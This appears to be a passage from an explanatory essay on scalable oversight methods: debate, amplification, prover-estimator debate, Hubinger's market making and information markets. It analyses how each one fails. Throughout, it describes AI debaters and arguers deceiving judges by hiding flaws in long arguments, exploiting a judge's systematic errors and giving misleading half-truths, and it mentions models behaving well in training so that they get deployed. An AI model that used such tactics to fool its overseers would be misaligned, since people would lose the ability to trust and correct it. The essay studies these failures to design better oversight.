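The assumption that the judge makes no errors is also strong. In a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied, the debaters might narrow the dispute to one inference, such as that two constructions are the same because a theorem allows only one. A judge can follow that logic without knowing what the constructions are. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and leave open whether people would notice a false step written in words they don't understand.

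### When amplification breaks down

Some questions don't split into pieces that a person can judge separately. Suppose the payment redesign first checks whether it has already processed a payment and, if not, charges the customer and records the payment. One assistant confirms that the check works, and another that the charge and the record work. But if two copies of the same request arrive together, both may pass the check before either leaves a record, and the customer pays twice. Both assistants answered correctly, but the person also needed to ask whether a second request could arrive between the check and the record. Somebody who knew to ask that would already understand much of the problem.

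Errors also accumulate. If each addition is right 99% of the time and any mistake makes the total wrong, seven additions give the right total 93% of the time. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, and the chance that all are right is about one in 29,000. Christiano and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly with each extra level. Asking each sub-question several times would reduce only random errors.

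Sub-questions can also be circular. A person who wants the total of the eight numbers might ask for their average and multiply by eight, while another who wants the average might ask for the total and divide by eight. If the model wrongly answers 200 for the total, the second person's calculation will train it to answer 25 for the average, and the first person's will then train it to answer 200 for the total. Each step is valid, but training reinforces the wrong total, as it would any other total the model started with.

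The remedy is to require every sub-question to be smaller than the question it came from, so that each chain of sub-questions ends in something a person can check. This is easy for sums, because adding four numbers is a smaller problem than adding eight. But it is hard to say whether "How relevant is this experiment?" is smaller than "Is this system safe?", and answering the first may require a view on the second.

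Amplification can return "undecided" in a limited way. In the 2018 experiments, a program stood in for the person and returned a question mark whenever the answers it received were inconsistent or inconclusive. For example, to find the distance between two points in a network, it requested the first stop on the route, and returned a question mark if that stop wasn't next to the starting point. This check catches answers that contradict each other. It would miss the false total of 200, because that agrees with the false average of 25, and it would also miss the confident answers about the redesign.

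### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob beat the false total of 180 by working out which half was wrong. But sometimes a debater knows that an argument is wrong and cannot find the mistake. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Li and colleagues credit Barnes with pointing out in 2020.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain it with prime numbers. Alice claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two very large primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime, but there is no publicly known fast way to find the two factors. As evidence, Alice divides all the smaller numbers above 1 into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob has run the test and knows that at least one range does, but cannot tell which. If Bob picks a range at random, it probably contains no factor, and Alice wins the debate.

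A judge can't rely on spot checks to find a single false step in a long argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it, and would need to check 950 for a 95% chance.

The judge can't simply believe Bob either, because Bob could say "there is a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it" about a long argument that is entirely correct. Whether or not the argument contains a mistake, the judge sees a complicated argument, an opponent who doubts it, and steps that look fine whenever anyone checks them. In this example Bob could run the prime test for the judge, but an expert whose doubts come from having seen thousands of similar arguments may have nothing so easy to show.

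The problem arose in practice, without prompting, when people debated physics questions. It also affects amplification. A person could split the question of whether the number is prime into the same ranges, get confident answers from a model that cannot find factors, and conclude that the number is prime.

### Charging for challenges

In some versions of debate, debaters must give up a small part of their score to pursue a sub-claim. After each round, both say whether they are willing to do this. If only one is willing, that debater chooses the next sub-claim. If both are willing, one of them is picked at random to choose. If neither is willing, the debate ends.

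The charge deals well with circular arguments. Suppose Alice defends the total of 200 by citing the average, and the average by citing the total. Bob gives a different total and declines to pay. If Alice also declines, the judge sees two unsupported answers and has no reason to believe either. If Alice keeps paying, she accumulates charges without reaching a claim the judge can check. A debater with the correct total can afford to pay, because three levels down the judge can check an addition that will settle the dispute.

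It also discourages pointless objections. Otherwise, Bob could challenge every part of a correct claim to increase the work needed to defend it.

Deducting points when a debater has the judge check a step does little about obfuscated arguments. If one of 1,000 steps is false and Bob doesn't know which, giving up one point to challenge a step is worthwhile only if a win is worth more than 1,000 points. Alice, meanwhile, can safely give up points to show the judge almost any other step.

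### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a method in which Alice cannot leave any part of an argument unexplored, and so cannot hide a flaw there. The method aims for the honest debater to need little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and for the number of human judgements to stay fixed however much computation the problem needs. For example, people could give feedback on a whole contract by reading a small, fixed number of its sentences. The method also covers judges whose verdicts vary at random, and the main theorem for that case has a formal version in Lean.

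In the sum, Alice would write out all seven additions at the start. Bob could read every step, so he would point to the false one without having to guess, and the judge would check only that addition.

Alice must write out every step in a form that people can judge, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a significant sacrifice. A system that changed a program would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. It could write out the steps for a million additions, but not for a count of all the primes below a 100-digit number, or for a judgement that rests on patterns in its training data and that it cannot express as steps.

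Bob may be unnecessary if Alice has to write everything down. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single AI system proves its answer to a verifier that can consult human judgement, with similar limits on how much work each party does.

### Putting probabilities on sub-claims

Prover-estimator debate keeps the short path and changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to say which of them is false and instead gives probabilities that they are true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They continue with that sub-claim until they reach one that the judge can decide, at which point Alice earns

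$$a\,(v-p)$$

where $p$ is Bob's probability, $v$ is 1 if the judge finds the sub-claim true and 0 otherwise, and $a$ is $+1$ if Alice said "too low" and $-1$ if Alice said "too high". Bob loses whatever Alice earns. Earlier rounds work in the same way, except that Bob's probabilities for the next level take the place of the judge's verdict.

Suppose that one of ten sub-claims is false and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the sub-claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. She therefore no longer benefits from making an argument whose flaw neither side can find. To gain on average, she must know something about the sub-claims that Bob's probabilities leave out.

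Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can find good enough probabilities with computation comparable to Alice's, as long as each claim is split into only a few sub-claims. Bob has to consider every combination of true and false sub-claims, and in the proof the amount of computation he needs includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ sub-claims. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

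### How stable an argument has to be

The method needs its main assumption to ensure that an honest Alice can also win. Without it, Bob could put a small doubt on each of many true sub-claims. If these doubts add up to a large doubt about the conclusion, Bob can reject it without being noticeably wrong about any sub-claim.

Let $z$ be the true answers to the sub-claims and $M$ the rule that combines them into a verdict. Let $z'$ be a set of answers in which each one has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every such $\varepsilon$ and $z'$,

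$$P\big(M(z') \neq M(z)\big) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

A small $\rho$ means that small doubts about the evidence can cause only small doubts about the conclusion.

Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 60 studies support it, and 40 do. Ten of those 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If the ten are chosen at random, each supporting study has a one in four chance of being wrong and the verdict changes every time, so $\rho = 4$. If only 31 studies support the drug, a single error is enough and $\rho = 31$. In a proof with 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, $\rho = 1{,}000$. Bob can then reject the whole proof by giving each step a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

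True arguments can therefore lose because they are fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol provides no way to distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones. They also think people should distrust any argument that depends on many imprecise judgements all being exactly right. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on stability, since on average an honest Bob can beat false arguments whether or not they are stable. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 revision corrects this.

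Alice could make a better case that the payment redesign is sound with many overlapping tests than with one long chain of reasoning, because Bob might doubt any single test but could hardly doubt most of them. It is useful to demand this kind of evidence from a supplier, although it doesn't exist for some true claims.

Li and colleagues use simpler rules that let a judge decide the same class of problems. Bob can win at once by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If Alice says that 40 of the 60 studies support the drug when no more than half do, at least ten of her 40 claims are false. A random choice among the 40 therefore catches Alice in a false claim at least a quarter of the time.

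The chance of catching a false claim in one run is at least $1/\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of levels. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, this bound is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs are enough for a 95% chance of catching the claim at least once. If each claim had 99 sub-claims, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims at the bottom level.

This doesn't help with the sum of eight numbers. An error in either half makes the total wrong, so $\rho = 2$ at each split, and two splits lead to four pairs. If Bob can't add, he still has a one in four chance of picking the false pair.

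In the newer method, from Li and colleagues, honesty is the best strategy on every question whatever the other side does, which should make training more stable. In prover-estimator debate, honesty is rewarded only on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues also prove that a protocol that uses only the judge's verdicts, with no other information about how people judge, needs a number of queries that grows at least as fast as $\rho^d$. Doing better would require some knowledge of the structure of human judgement, such as which verdicts tend to go together.

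### Who wins when nobody can tell?

A method falls back safely if it withholds credit when the judge has no good grounds for a verdict. The table shows what happens to two arguments that a judge could easily confuse. Its entries for doubly-efficient debate cover the case where Alice can write the argument out in full.

| Method | False argument, flaw hard to locate | True argument that one error would overturn |
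|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Usually a wrong answer | Right answer if every sub-answer is right |
| Original debate | Alice usually wins | Alice wins |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Bob wins | Alice wins |
| Prover-estimator debate | Bob wins on average | Bob can win |
| Li and colleagues' debate | Bob wins | Bob can win |

In the original debate proposal, Irving and colleagues suggest a way to return "undecided": the judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. For example, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank as holiday destinations. To win, Bob would have to name an advantage of one that nothing about the other offsets.

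In a game, Alice could claim that 100 moves are too few to settle who wins. She and Bob then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay him. If Bob hasn't won after 100 moves, Alice has shown that her claim was right.

It is hard to decide how easily such a plea of ignorance should succeed. If it always works, debaters will learn to say that nobody can know anything. Developers would notice that, but they might miss the opposite failure, in which Alice should have admitted ignorance and Bob couldn't show it. Obfuscated arguments are an example, because Bob's honest reply is that there is a flaw somewhere, and nothing in the debate demonstrates it.

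Developers can also check whether a debate converges. If the judge's opinion still changes with every statement at the end, they could treat the question as undecided. However, a judge whose opinion has stopped changing may still be wrong.

Because the newer protocols give Bob the benefit of the doubt, it matters which claim Alice has to prove. A win for Bob means that her claim is unproven, and it is safe only if people then do what they would have done without the claim. Suppose the payment company has Alice argue that the redesign is sound. If Bob wins, the company leaves the redesign out and keeps the 30,000 dollars' worth of fixes, just as it would under the fallback rule. If Alice instead has to argue that the redesign is flawed, Bob might win because the evidence for the flaw is a single delicate chain of reasoning. If the company took that win as proof of soundness, it would install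 a redesign that could cost it 130,000 dollars.

Prover-estimator debate also lets developers detect when training as a whole has failed, even if they cannot judge any of the individual answers. If the debaters cannot find stable arguments that they know to be true, Alice's average reward falls below a threshold that developers can calculate in advance.

### When the judge's small verdicts are wrong together

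In all these protocols, a person eventually answers a small question, and the answer is treated as correct. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is reasonable for AI safety research. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, helped invent debate and design prover-estimator debate.

Their first objection is that the pieces of a fuzzy task may still be fuzzy. For example, people deciding whether a new system is safe must judge the relevance of an experiment on another model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Experts may disagree about the experiment's relevance as much as about the system's safety, and a mistake could invalidate every safety assessment that cites the experiment. Splitting the task still helps if people judge the pieces better than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say nobody yet knows how often they do in safety research.

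The second objection concerns how to combine judgments about the separate pieces. Suppose five experiments each suggest that a system is safe, each has a 20% chance of being misleading, and the conclusion fails only if all five are. The chance of that is about 1 in 3,000 if the errors are independent, but 1 in 5 if all five experiments depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false. Debate as Irving and colleagues first described it breaks a claim into a deductive argument and offers no good way to tell whether the errors are independent or shared. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing protocols are not suitable for overall safety assessments.

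Stability partly addresses this. The definition above covers every way the errors might be related, including the case where all five experiments fail together. For this argument $\rho = 1$, so the chance of a wrong conclusion is at most 20%. That bound is safe but very cautious, because it stays at 20% even if the experiments are independent. A tighter bound requires someone to estimate how closely the errors are related, which is itself a fuzzy judgement. Bob can state such relationships within one split, but only for a few sub-claims, because covering more would take too much work.

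Stability offers less protection against errors in the judge's own verdicts. In a debate over the sum of 1,024 numbers, the path has ten additions. If the judge makes random errors 1% of the time, it will get all ten right in 90% of debates. But if the judge always gets the same 1% of sums wrong, the full tree of 1,023 additions will contain about ten of them. A dishonest Bob who knows the judge's weaknesses can steer an honest Alice to one of these and win almost every time. The short path that makes debate efficient gives no protection here, because an opponent chooses it.

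Irving and colleagues suggest dealing with biased judges by taking a majority vote, giving more weight to people who judge well, training judges, and finding out which questions they cannot judge reliably.

Another approach is to arrange the argument to avoid questions the judge gets wrong. If the judge always gets 42 + 23 wrong, an honest Alice could pair 42 with 6 instead. A dishonest Alice could use the same freedom to put a false step where the judge will miss it, so it would be safer to choose the pairs at random. With eight numbers and a judge who gets 1% of sums wrong, about 7% of random arrangements would contain a sum the judge gets wrong. Taking the majority verdict from three separate arrangements would reduce the risk to a little over 1%.

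This works for sums because there are many independent ways to calculate the same total, and the judge's mistakes are scattered among them. But a reviewer who wrongly believes that a set of tests measures honesty will make the same mistake in every line of reasoning that concludes the system is honest.

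## What does a market on the judge's own verdict settle on?

A judge in a debate hears only what two debaters choose to argue. Evan Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed a scheme that aims for the opinion a judge would hold after hearing every argument that might change it. Developers train two models, a predictor and an arguer. For a yes-or-no question, the training goes like this:

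1. The predictor estimates what probability the judge will finally give to "yes".
2. The arguer writes an argument that should move this estimate as far as possible, in either direction. It can question the predictor first to find out what would work.
3. The predictor reads the argument and gives a new estimate.
4. The two models repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops moving.
5. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, which developers use to score the predictor.

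Developers then deploy the predictor alone. Users ask it a question and get its estimate of what the judge would have concluded. Hubinger would discard the arguer, because it has only learned to shift the estimates of a predictor that keeps adapting to it.

Write $p_t$ for the estimate in round $t$ and $p^*$ for the judge's final probability. The predictor's loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

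$$L_{\text{predictor},t} = -p^*\log p_t-(1-p^*)\log(1-p_t)$$

It is smallest when $p_t = p^*$. The arguer's loss is

$$L_{\text{arguer},t} = -\,|p_{t+1}-p_t|$$

so its reward is the size of the change it causes. In the last round, developers can use $p^*$ in place of the next estimate.

### Three rounds on the payment redesign

Suppose the question is whether the payment redesign is sound, and the judge is one of the company's engineers.

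| Round | Estimate | Argument | Arguer's reward | Predictor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | If two copies of a request arrive together, the customer may pay twice | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.30 | The software locks each payment until it has dealt with the first copy | 0.55 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0.85 | In a test, 10,000 doubled requests led to no double charges | 0.05 | 0.34 |

The judge reads all three arguments and settles on 0.90. The estimate of 0.30 has by far the highest loss, because the predictor responded to the objection without predicting the answer to it. After training on many such questions, the predictor may learn that this objection usually has an answer, and start near 0.90. The objection would then hardly move the estimate, and the arguer would have to find a new argument.

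Hubinger compares the estimate to a price in a prediction market, where a "yes" or "no" share pays a dollar if that answer turns out to be right. If "yes" costs 0.70 dollars, "no" costs 0.30, and a trader can buy 333 "no" shares for 100 dollars. If the trader then makes the argument about doubled requests and the price of "yes" falls to 0.30, the shares are worth about 233 dollars. Any argument that moves the price far enough is profitable, so a stable price suggests that nobody has such an argument left.

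### Paying for changes of mind

The idea resembles an older one from Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar*. Suppose a manager wants to know whether to follow a plan, and the only person with much evidence is an expert the manager doesn't trust. The manager can check that each piece of evidence is real, but the expert chooses which pieces to show and so can probably make a case for either answer. Grace suggests paying the expert every time the manager changes their mind within a set period.

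Suppose the expert knows five facts in favour of the plan and four against, all of equal weight. The manager starts out against the plan, then sides with whichever answer has more support among the facts shown so far. The expert can show one fact in favour, then two against, two in favour, two against and two in favour. Each step changes the manager's mind, and the expert collects five payments. The manager ends up in favour, which is the right answer given all nine facts. Stopping one step earlier would leave the manager with the wrong answer and lose the expert the fifth payment.

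The manager could cheat by never admitting to a change of mind. Grace's solution is for the manager to commit in advance to acting or betting on whatever they believe when the period ends.

Grace's scheme depends on evidence that the buyer can verify piece by piece, but Hubinger's arguer can write anything, including lies. Hubinger proposes saving a copy of the arguer with each argument, so that in the next round the arguer can question its earlier self or inspect how the argument was produced. If a lie moves the estimate from 0.70 to 0.30, exposing the lie and moving the estimate back earns 0.40. The predictor should eventually learn that lies don't affect the final verdict, and lying would then earn nothing. This works only for lies that someone can expose in a way the judge understands.

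### Why the arguer has to be short-sighted

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate and amplification, eventually judged Grace's scheme untenable, because a liar who plans ahead would split the information into ever smaller pieces to collect more rewards. Hubinger's scheme therefore needs an arguer that cares only about its next reward, a property researchers call myopia.

Suppose the whole truth about a question would move the estimate from 0.5 to 0.9, and a misleading half of it would move the estimate down to 0.2. A myopic arguer tells the whole truth at once, because a move of 0.4 brings a larger reward than a move of 0.3. An arguer that maximises its total reward tells the misleading half first and the rest afterwards, for a total of 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0. But myopic arguers aren't always candid. In the table above, a myopic arguer would also open with the objection about doubled requests,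 because nothing else moves the estimate as far from 0.70.

Hubinger counts the market's need for myopia as an advantage over debate. Debaters must plan across a whole debate but should not care about anything beyond it, because a debater that did might behave well during training only so that developers deploy it. Checking where a model's planning stops seems very difficult to Hubinger, but checking whether it plans more than one step ahead at all seems easier.

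The predictor also has to be myopic, because predictions can be self-fulfilling. If judges tend to adopt the forecast they see, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 would both turn out accurate, and a predictor that planned ahead could choose between them on grounds other than accuracy. Hubinger wants a model that predicts as though its prediction had no influence.

To enforce all this, he would add a penalty to each model's loss. The judge, with the predictor's help, would estimate the probability that the model is looking beyond the current step, and the penalty would grow with that probability. But this is another question that people may be unable to answer, and the predictor is itself one of the models being checked.

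### What the price means when the judge cannot tell

Neither loss depends on whether the redesign is sound. The predictor learns to predict the judge's conclusions, which is useful only to the extent that the judge is right.

If an engineer knows they cannot assess the redesign and stays at 50% whatever anyone argues, the estimate will settle at 0.5 and the arguer will earn nothing. The company should leave the redesign out at any probability below 0.65, so it will keep the fixes, as it would under the fallback rule. Market making therefore fails safely when the judge reliably admits ignorance.

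The predictor's average loss is lowest when its estimate equals the mean of the judge's possible verdicts, weighted by their predicted probabilities. It will therefore give 0.5 both when the judge is predicted to end up undecided and when the judge is predicted to be equally likely to end up certain of "yes" or certain of "no". A user who sees only the estimate cannot tell these cases apart.

A judge who is confused but confident causes more trouble, because the predictor passes on any confusion it can predict. Suppose the engineer gives a probability of 0.95 to any redesign that comes with over 100 pages of test results and 0.05 to the rest. Half of all redesigns are sound, and the page count has nothing to do with which ones. The predictor will learn to go by the number of pages, and no argument will change its estimate. At a price of 0.95, the company would install the redesign expecting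 to gain 60,000 dollars on average, but would actually lose an average of 30,000. More training would only make the predictor better at reproducing the mistake. If the engineer's verdicts had instead depended on something the predictor could not foresee, such as mood, the predictor would have averaged over them and its estimate would have stayed near 0.5.

Recchia and colleagues' experiment showed that people who cannot judge a question often don't stay at 50%. Hubinger accepts that a false argument may convince a judge more than any true one, even after the judge has heard every reply. He thinks market making probably handles this better than debate because it isn't limited to two positions, but he doesn't hold this view strongly.

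### A question from 1690

Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea. People have argued about this for centuries since without settling it, and they still don't fully understand when it is rational to vote or what stops harmful ideas from spreading wildly under free speech. If developers always stopped after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor would learn to predict what the person thought at that moment, which might be close to random because it would depend on the person's background and psychology. Wei Dai added that stopping then would do less harm if people could stay uncertain until they had heard enough, but that most people find this hard.

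Wei Dai then asked about continuing until the estimate converges and discarding questions that take too long. Hubinger replied that convergence was the stopping rule he had in mind. This approach keeps half-finished arguments out of the training data, but it also excludes every question like the one from 1690. The predictor would learn only from questions that judges settle fairly quickly, and users might still ask it questions that take longer.

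Hubinger said he could not really answer what it would do then, because that depends on facts about neural networks that nobody knows well. Suppose the judge's opinion settled within 12 rounds on every training question. A predictor of the judge's settled opinion and a predictor of the judge's opinion after 20 rounds would then give identical answers throughout training, but they could give opposite answers on a question that takes 200 rounds to settle.

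He expected that scaling up the methods of 2020 would produce a model that tried to trick people. If it wasn't deceptive, it would probably pursue some odd substitute for the judge's opinion. If it did try to report what the judge would think after some number of rounds, he guessed that it would average over different numbers of rounds, with longer arguments getting exponentially less weight. With an average of 20 rounds, everything beyond round 200 would have a combined weight of about one in 22,000, so the answer for 1690 would depend almost entirely on the judge's opinions early in the argument.

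Wei Dai was especially concerned about urgent decisions with very high stakes, such as whether to support a proposed system of government based on AI. Opinions on that could take far longer to settle than any in the training data.

An estimate can also converge for bad reasons. One commenter gives the example of an argument that is just an instruction to run out of the room. If the judge obeys, no later argument can have any effect, so the estimate stops changing.

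### Can arguments rely on the predictor?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that market making cannot handle questions as hard as debate can. A judge in a debate only has to recognise the better of two arguments, but a judge in market making has to get from the arguments to the right answer. By the usual analogy with complexity theory, market making can therefore solve only problems in NP, while debate can solve those in PSPACE. Hubinger replied that arguments could cite the predictor's answers to smaller questions. For example, the judge could add up a long list of numbers by trusting the predictor's total for each half and checking only the sum of the two totals. In theory, this lets market making settle any question that a computer can decide.

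Shah doubted that judges could safely trust those answers during training. The arguer can cite a wrong answer, and if the judge accepts it, developers will train the predictor on the resulting verdict. Wrong answers and wrong verdicts can then reinforce each other, as in amplification. Shah thought this might not matter in practice, because there are usually many ways to argue for the truth and they are unlikely to all fail in the same way. Both he and Hubinger wanted to see experiments.

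Another commenter suggested that correct answers would gradually spread from simple questions to harder ones, because a judge who knows that a half-trained predictor does better on simple questions should prefer arguments that cite simple questions. As with amplification, this spread is more plausible for arithmetic than for subjects where nobody can tell which questions are simpler.

Shah also pointed out that the arguer can make misleading arguments. If 100 numbers total about 1,000, it might pick two of the largest, 20 and 30, claim to have picked them at random, and conclude that the total is about 2,500. If this sways the judge even slightly, the arguer has a reason to try it. Hubinger answers that a later argument can correct the judge, and once the predictor expects that, the trick will no longer earn the arguer anything. But the correction has to fit into the remaining rounds.

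### When it pays to be unpredictable

Shah's most serious objection concerns a case where the arguer does better if the predictor never learns to give the true answer. Some coins have been flipped, and the question is how many landed heads. Both models can see every coin, but the judge can look at only one per round. The judge estimates the total by adding the number of heads seen so far to half the number of coins not yet seen.

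Suppose 600 of 1,000 coins landed heads and there are ten rounds. If the arguer shows randomly chosen coins, the judge's final estimate will average about 501. The predictor will learn to predict 501, even though it has access to the true answer of 600. It cannot foresee which coin comes next, so each coin moves its prediction by about half a head, and the arguer earns that much in every round. If its prediction were fixed at 600 from the start, the arguer would earn nothing.

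An arguer that always showed heads would lead the judge to estimate 505 heads. The predictor would soon expect this, and the estimate would stop moving. But a single tail would then shift it by a whole head, so the arguer would have a reason to switch. Shah worried more generally that training might never settle, because whenever the predictor gets good at forecasting the verdict, the arguer gains by arguing differently.

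Hubinger replied that an arguer which stays unpredictable in order to affect how the predictor learns is not myopic in his sense. A myopic arguer takes the predictor as it is and picks the argument that most changes its prediction. This rules out deliberate randomising, but it doesn't seem to rule out the switching, because showing a tail to a predictor that expects heads is the best move for that round alone.

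Judges could avoid the problem by accepting only the right kind of argument, for example one that cites the predictor's counts for each half of the coins. Shah thought it unreasonable to expect judges to find such a rule for every question. He also doubted that the training would find the truth even with unlimited data and computing power. Models that train against each other provably approach the equilibrium of a zero-sum game such as debate, but market making is not zero-sum. Hubinger agreed that ordinary training would not guarantee the myopia he wanted. He suggested combining oversight with tools for inspecting the models, but said it was unknown whether that would work.

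### Market making between language models

Experiments have so far tested much less than the full proposal. In a small study, *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes (2024) showed that openly available language models could play the two roles, but did not implement the training.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues ran the procedure with 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families in *From Competition to Coordination* (November 2025). The same model played both predictor and arguer. The predictor gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The arguer wrote one sentence to raise or lower that probability as far as possible, and was told not to make anything up. The exchange ended after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of each other. The researchers then compared the accuracy of the first and final judgements on yes-or-no questions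 with known answers. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

| Models | Common misconceptions | Everyday dilemmas | General knowledge | Moral common sense | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.1 | +10.0 |
| Llama | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Results varied widely around these averages. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 model-test combinations, and two of the five GPT models got worse on four of the five tests. Llama's five-point gain on misconceptions comes mostly from one model, which improved by 17 points. Medium-sized models tended to benefit most. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gained between 11 and 18 points on every test. Gho and colleagues suggest that larger models had less room to improve and that the smallest could make little use of the arguments. They also report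 accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although debate sometimes produced a larger gain over its own starting point.

These gains don't show that Hubinger's scheme works. The researchers prompted the models but did not train them, so neither loss function was used. There was also no separate judge whose verdict the predictor had to forecast. Instead, the researchers compared the predictor's own answers with an answer key. Some of the improvement may come from letting a model answer up to ten times, since the baseline was a single answer.

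The stopping rule was also loose. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would count as settled, even though they have just moved from "no" to "yes" and may still be rising. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith on both sides and did not test the method against deceptive arguing, which the reward could encourage.

Using one model for both roles leaves out the gap in ability that makes oversight difficult. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied weaker models that judged stronger models' answers with the help of a critic. The critic helped only where it recognised wrong answers better than the judge did and the judge checked its claims instead of taking them on trust. If a judge in market making took arguments on trust, the predictor would learn to forecast which arguments the judge believes.

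Models may also be poor substitutes for human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped people correct mistaken beliefs but brought weaker models no comparable gains in most settings. A more direct test of market making would train the predictor on verdicts from people who don't know the answers, and include some questions that no argument they can follow will settle. An estimate near 0.5 on those questions would be a useful warning only if the people had stayed undecided.

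## How should a market price information the buyer cannot assess?

Market making pays an arguer for moving the judge's verdict, even if the judge ends up no better informed. An information market would instead pay sellers according to how much their information improves the buyer's decision. But buyers usually can't tell how much the information helps until they have read it, and sometimes not even then.

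### The inspection paradox

Suppose a security researcher offers the payment company a report on a flaw in its redesign. If the researcher describes the flaw first, the company's engineers can fix it without paying. If the researcher keeps it secret, the company has to pay for a report that may be worthless. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) pointed out this problem, which economists now call the buyer's inspection paradox.

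Arrow suggested that buyers might go by the average value of similar information in the past. If half of such reports are worth 20,000 dollars and the rest nothing, the company will pay up to 10,000 for any of them. It will therefore turn down a good report priced at 12,000 and buy a useless one priced at 8,000. Patents and other property rights help somewhat, but Arrow noted that anyone who uses information reveals some of it, and that it is hard to define where one piece ends and another begins. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding. Many relationships with investors never formed, and one explanation was that founders feared imitation.

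### An inspector that forgets

Buyers could inspect information without cheating the seller if they could reliably forget it afterwards. People can't do this on purpose, but a language model can read a document and keep no trace of it once its session ends. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built a simulated market around this idea, the Information Bazaar. It works like this:

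1. A buyer gives an agent a question and a budget, and the agent posts the question.
2. Sellers' agents reply with whole passages of text, each with a price.
3. The buyer's agent reads the passages, buys those that seem worth the price and erases the rest.
4. The agent can then ask follow-up questions and buy more passages.
5. It writes an answer from the passages it has bought.

The researchers stocked the market with 725 papers about language models and wrote questions that they knew particular passages answered. They compared agents that could read passages before buying with agents that saw only the titles of papers and sections. Reading first made Llama 2 about 18% more likely to buy the right passage and nothing else, GPT-4 about 17%, and GPT-3.5 about 5%. When a Llama 2 agent could read first, its answers also kept improving as it spent more, whereas when it bought by title they stopped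 improving after about 50 credits, or roughly five passages.

The agents were imperfect buyers. GPT-3.5 often bought the same information twice in different words, Llama 2 tended to avoid cheap passages, and the order of the offers influenced all three models. These models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current model would shop.

Sellers also need a reason to believe that the agent will forget. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, suggest running it in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The hardware can prove to the seller which program it is running, and that program can delete the report unless both sides agree to a sale. But attackers have extracted secrets from such hardware, for example by measuring how long operations take.

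Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting a secret among several hardware providers, so that nobody can read it without combining a set number of shares. Suppose three providers would have to collude, each break-in has a 50% chance of leaving evidence, and any evidence exposes all three. Each provider then has a one in eight chance of escaping detection and getting a third of the secret's value, and a seven in eight chance of paying a penalty. Stealing is worthwhile only if the secret is worth more than 21 times the penalty, so the scheme works for ordinary trade secrets but might fail for an extremely valuable one.

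Even an agent that forgets perfectly can leak information through its decision. If it buys only reports of real flaws and rejects this one, the company learns for free that the researcher probably hasn't found a flaw.

### Half the story can sell for more

The Bazaar lets buyers see what they are buying, but they still can't see what the seller has left out. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, show that this can reward sellers for misleading people. They assume a Bayesian buyer, one who holds probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule. After reading a message $m$ with price $c$, the buyer values it at

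$$\max_x \mathbb{E}[U(x)\mid m] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[U(x_0)\mid m] \;-\; c$$

where $U(x)$ is the benefit of choice $x$, and $x_0$ is what the buyer would have chosen without the message. The value is how much better the buyer now expects to do than by sticking with the old choice, minus the price.

In their example, the buyer forecasts an event and scores the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happens. Suppose the event is that the redesign turns out to be flawed, and the company starts with a probability of 0.1. The seller knows that a similar redesign failed at another firm, a claim that would raise the probability to 0.4. The seller also knows that the other firm had an outdated database, and this context would bring it down to 0.2. Ignoring the price, the expected gain from the claim alone is

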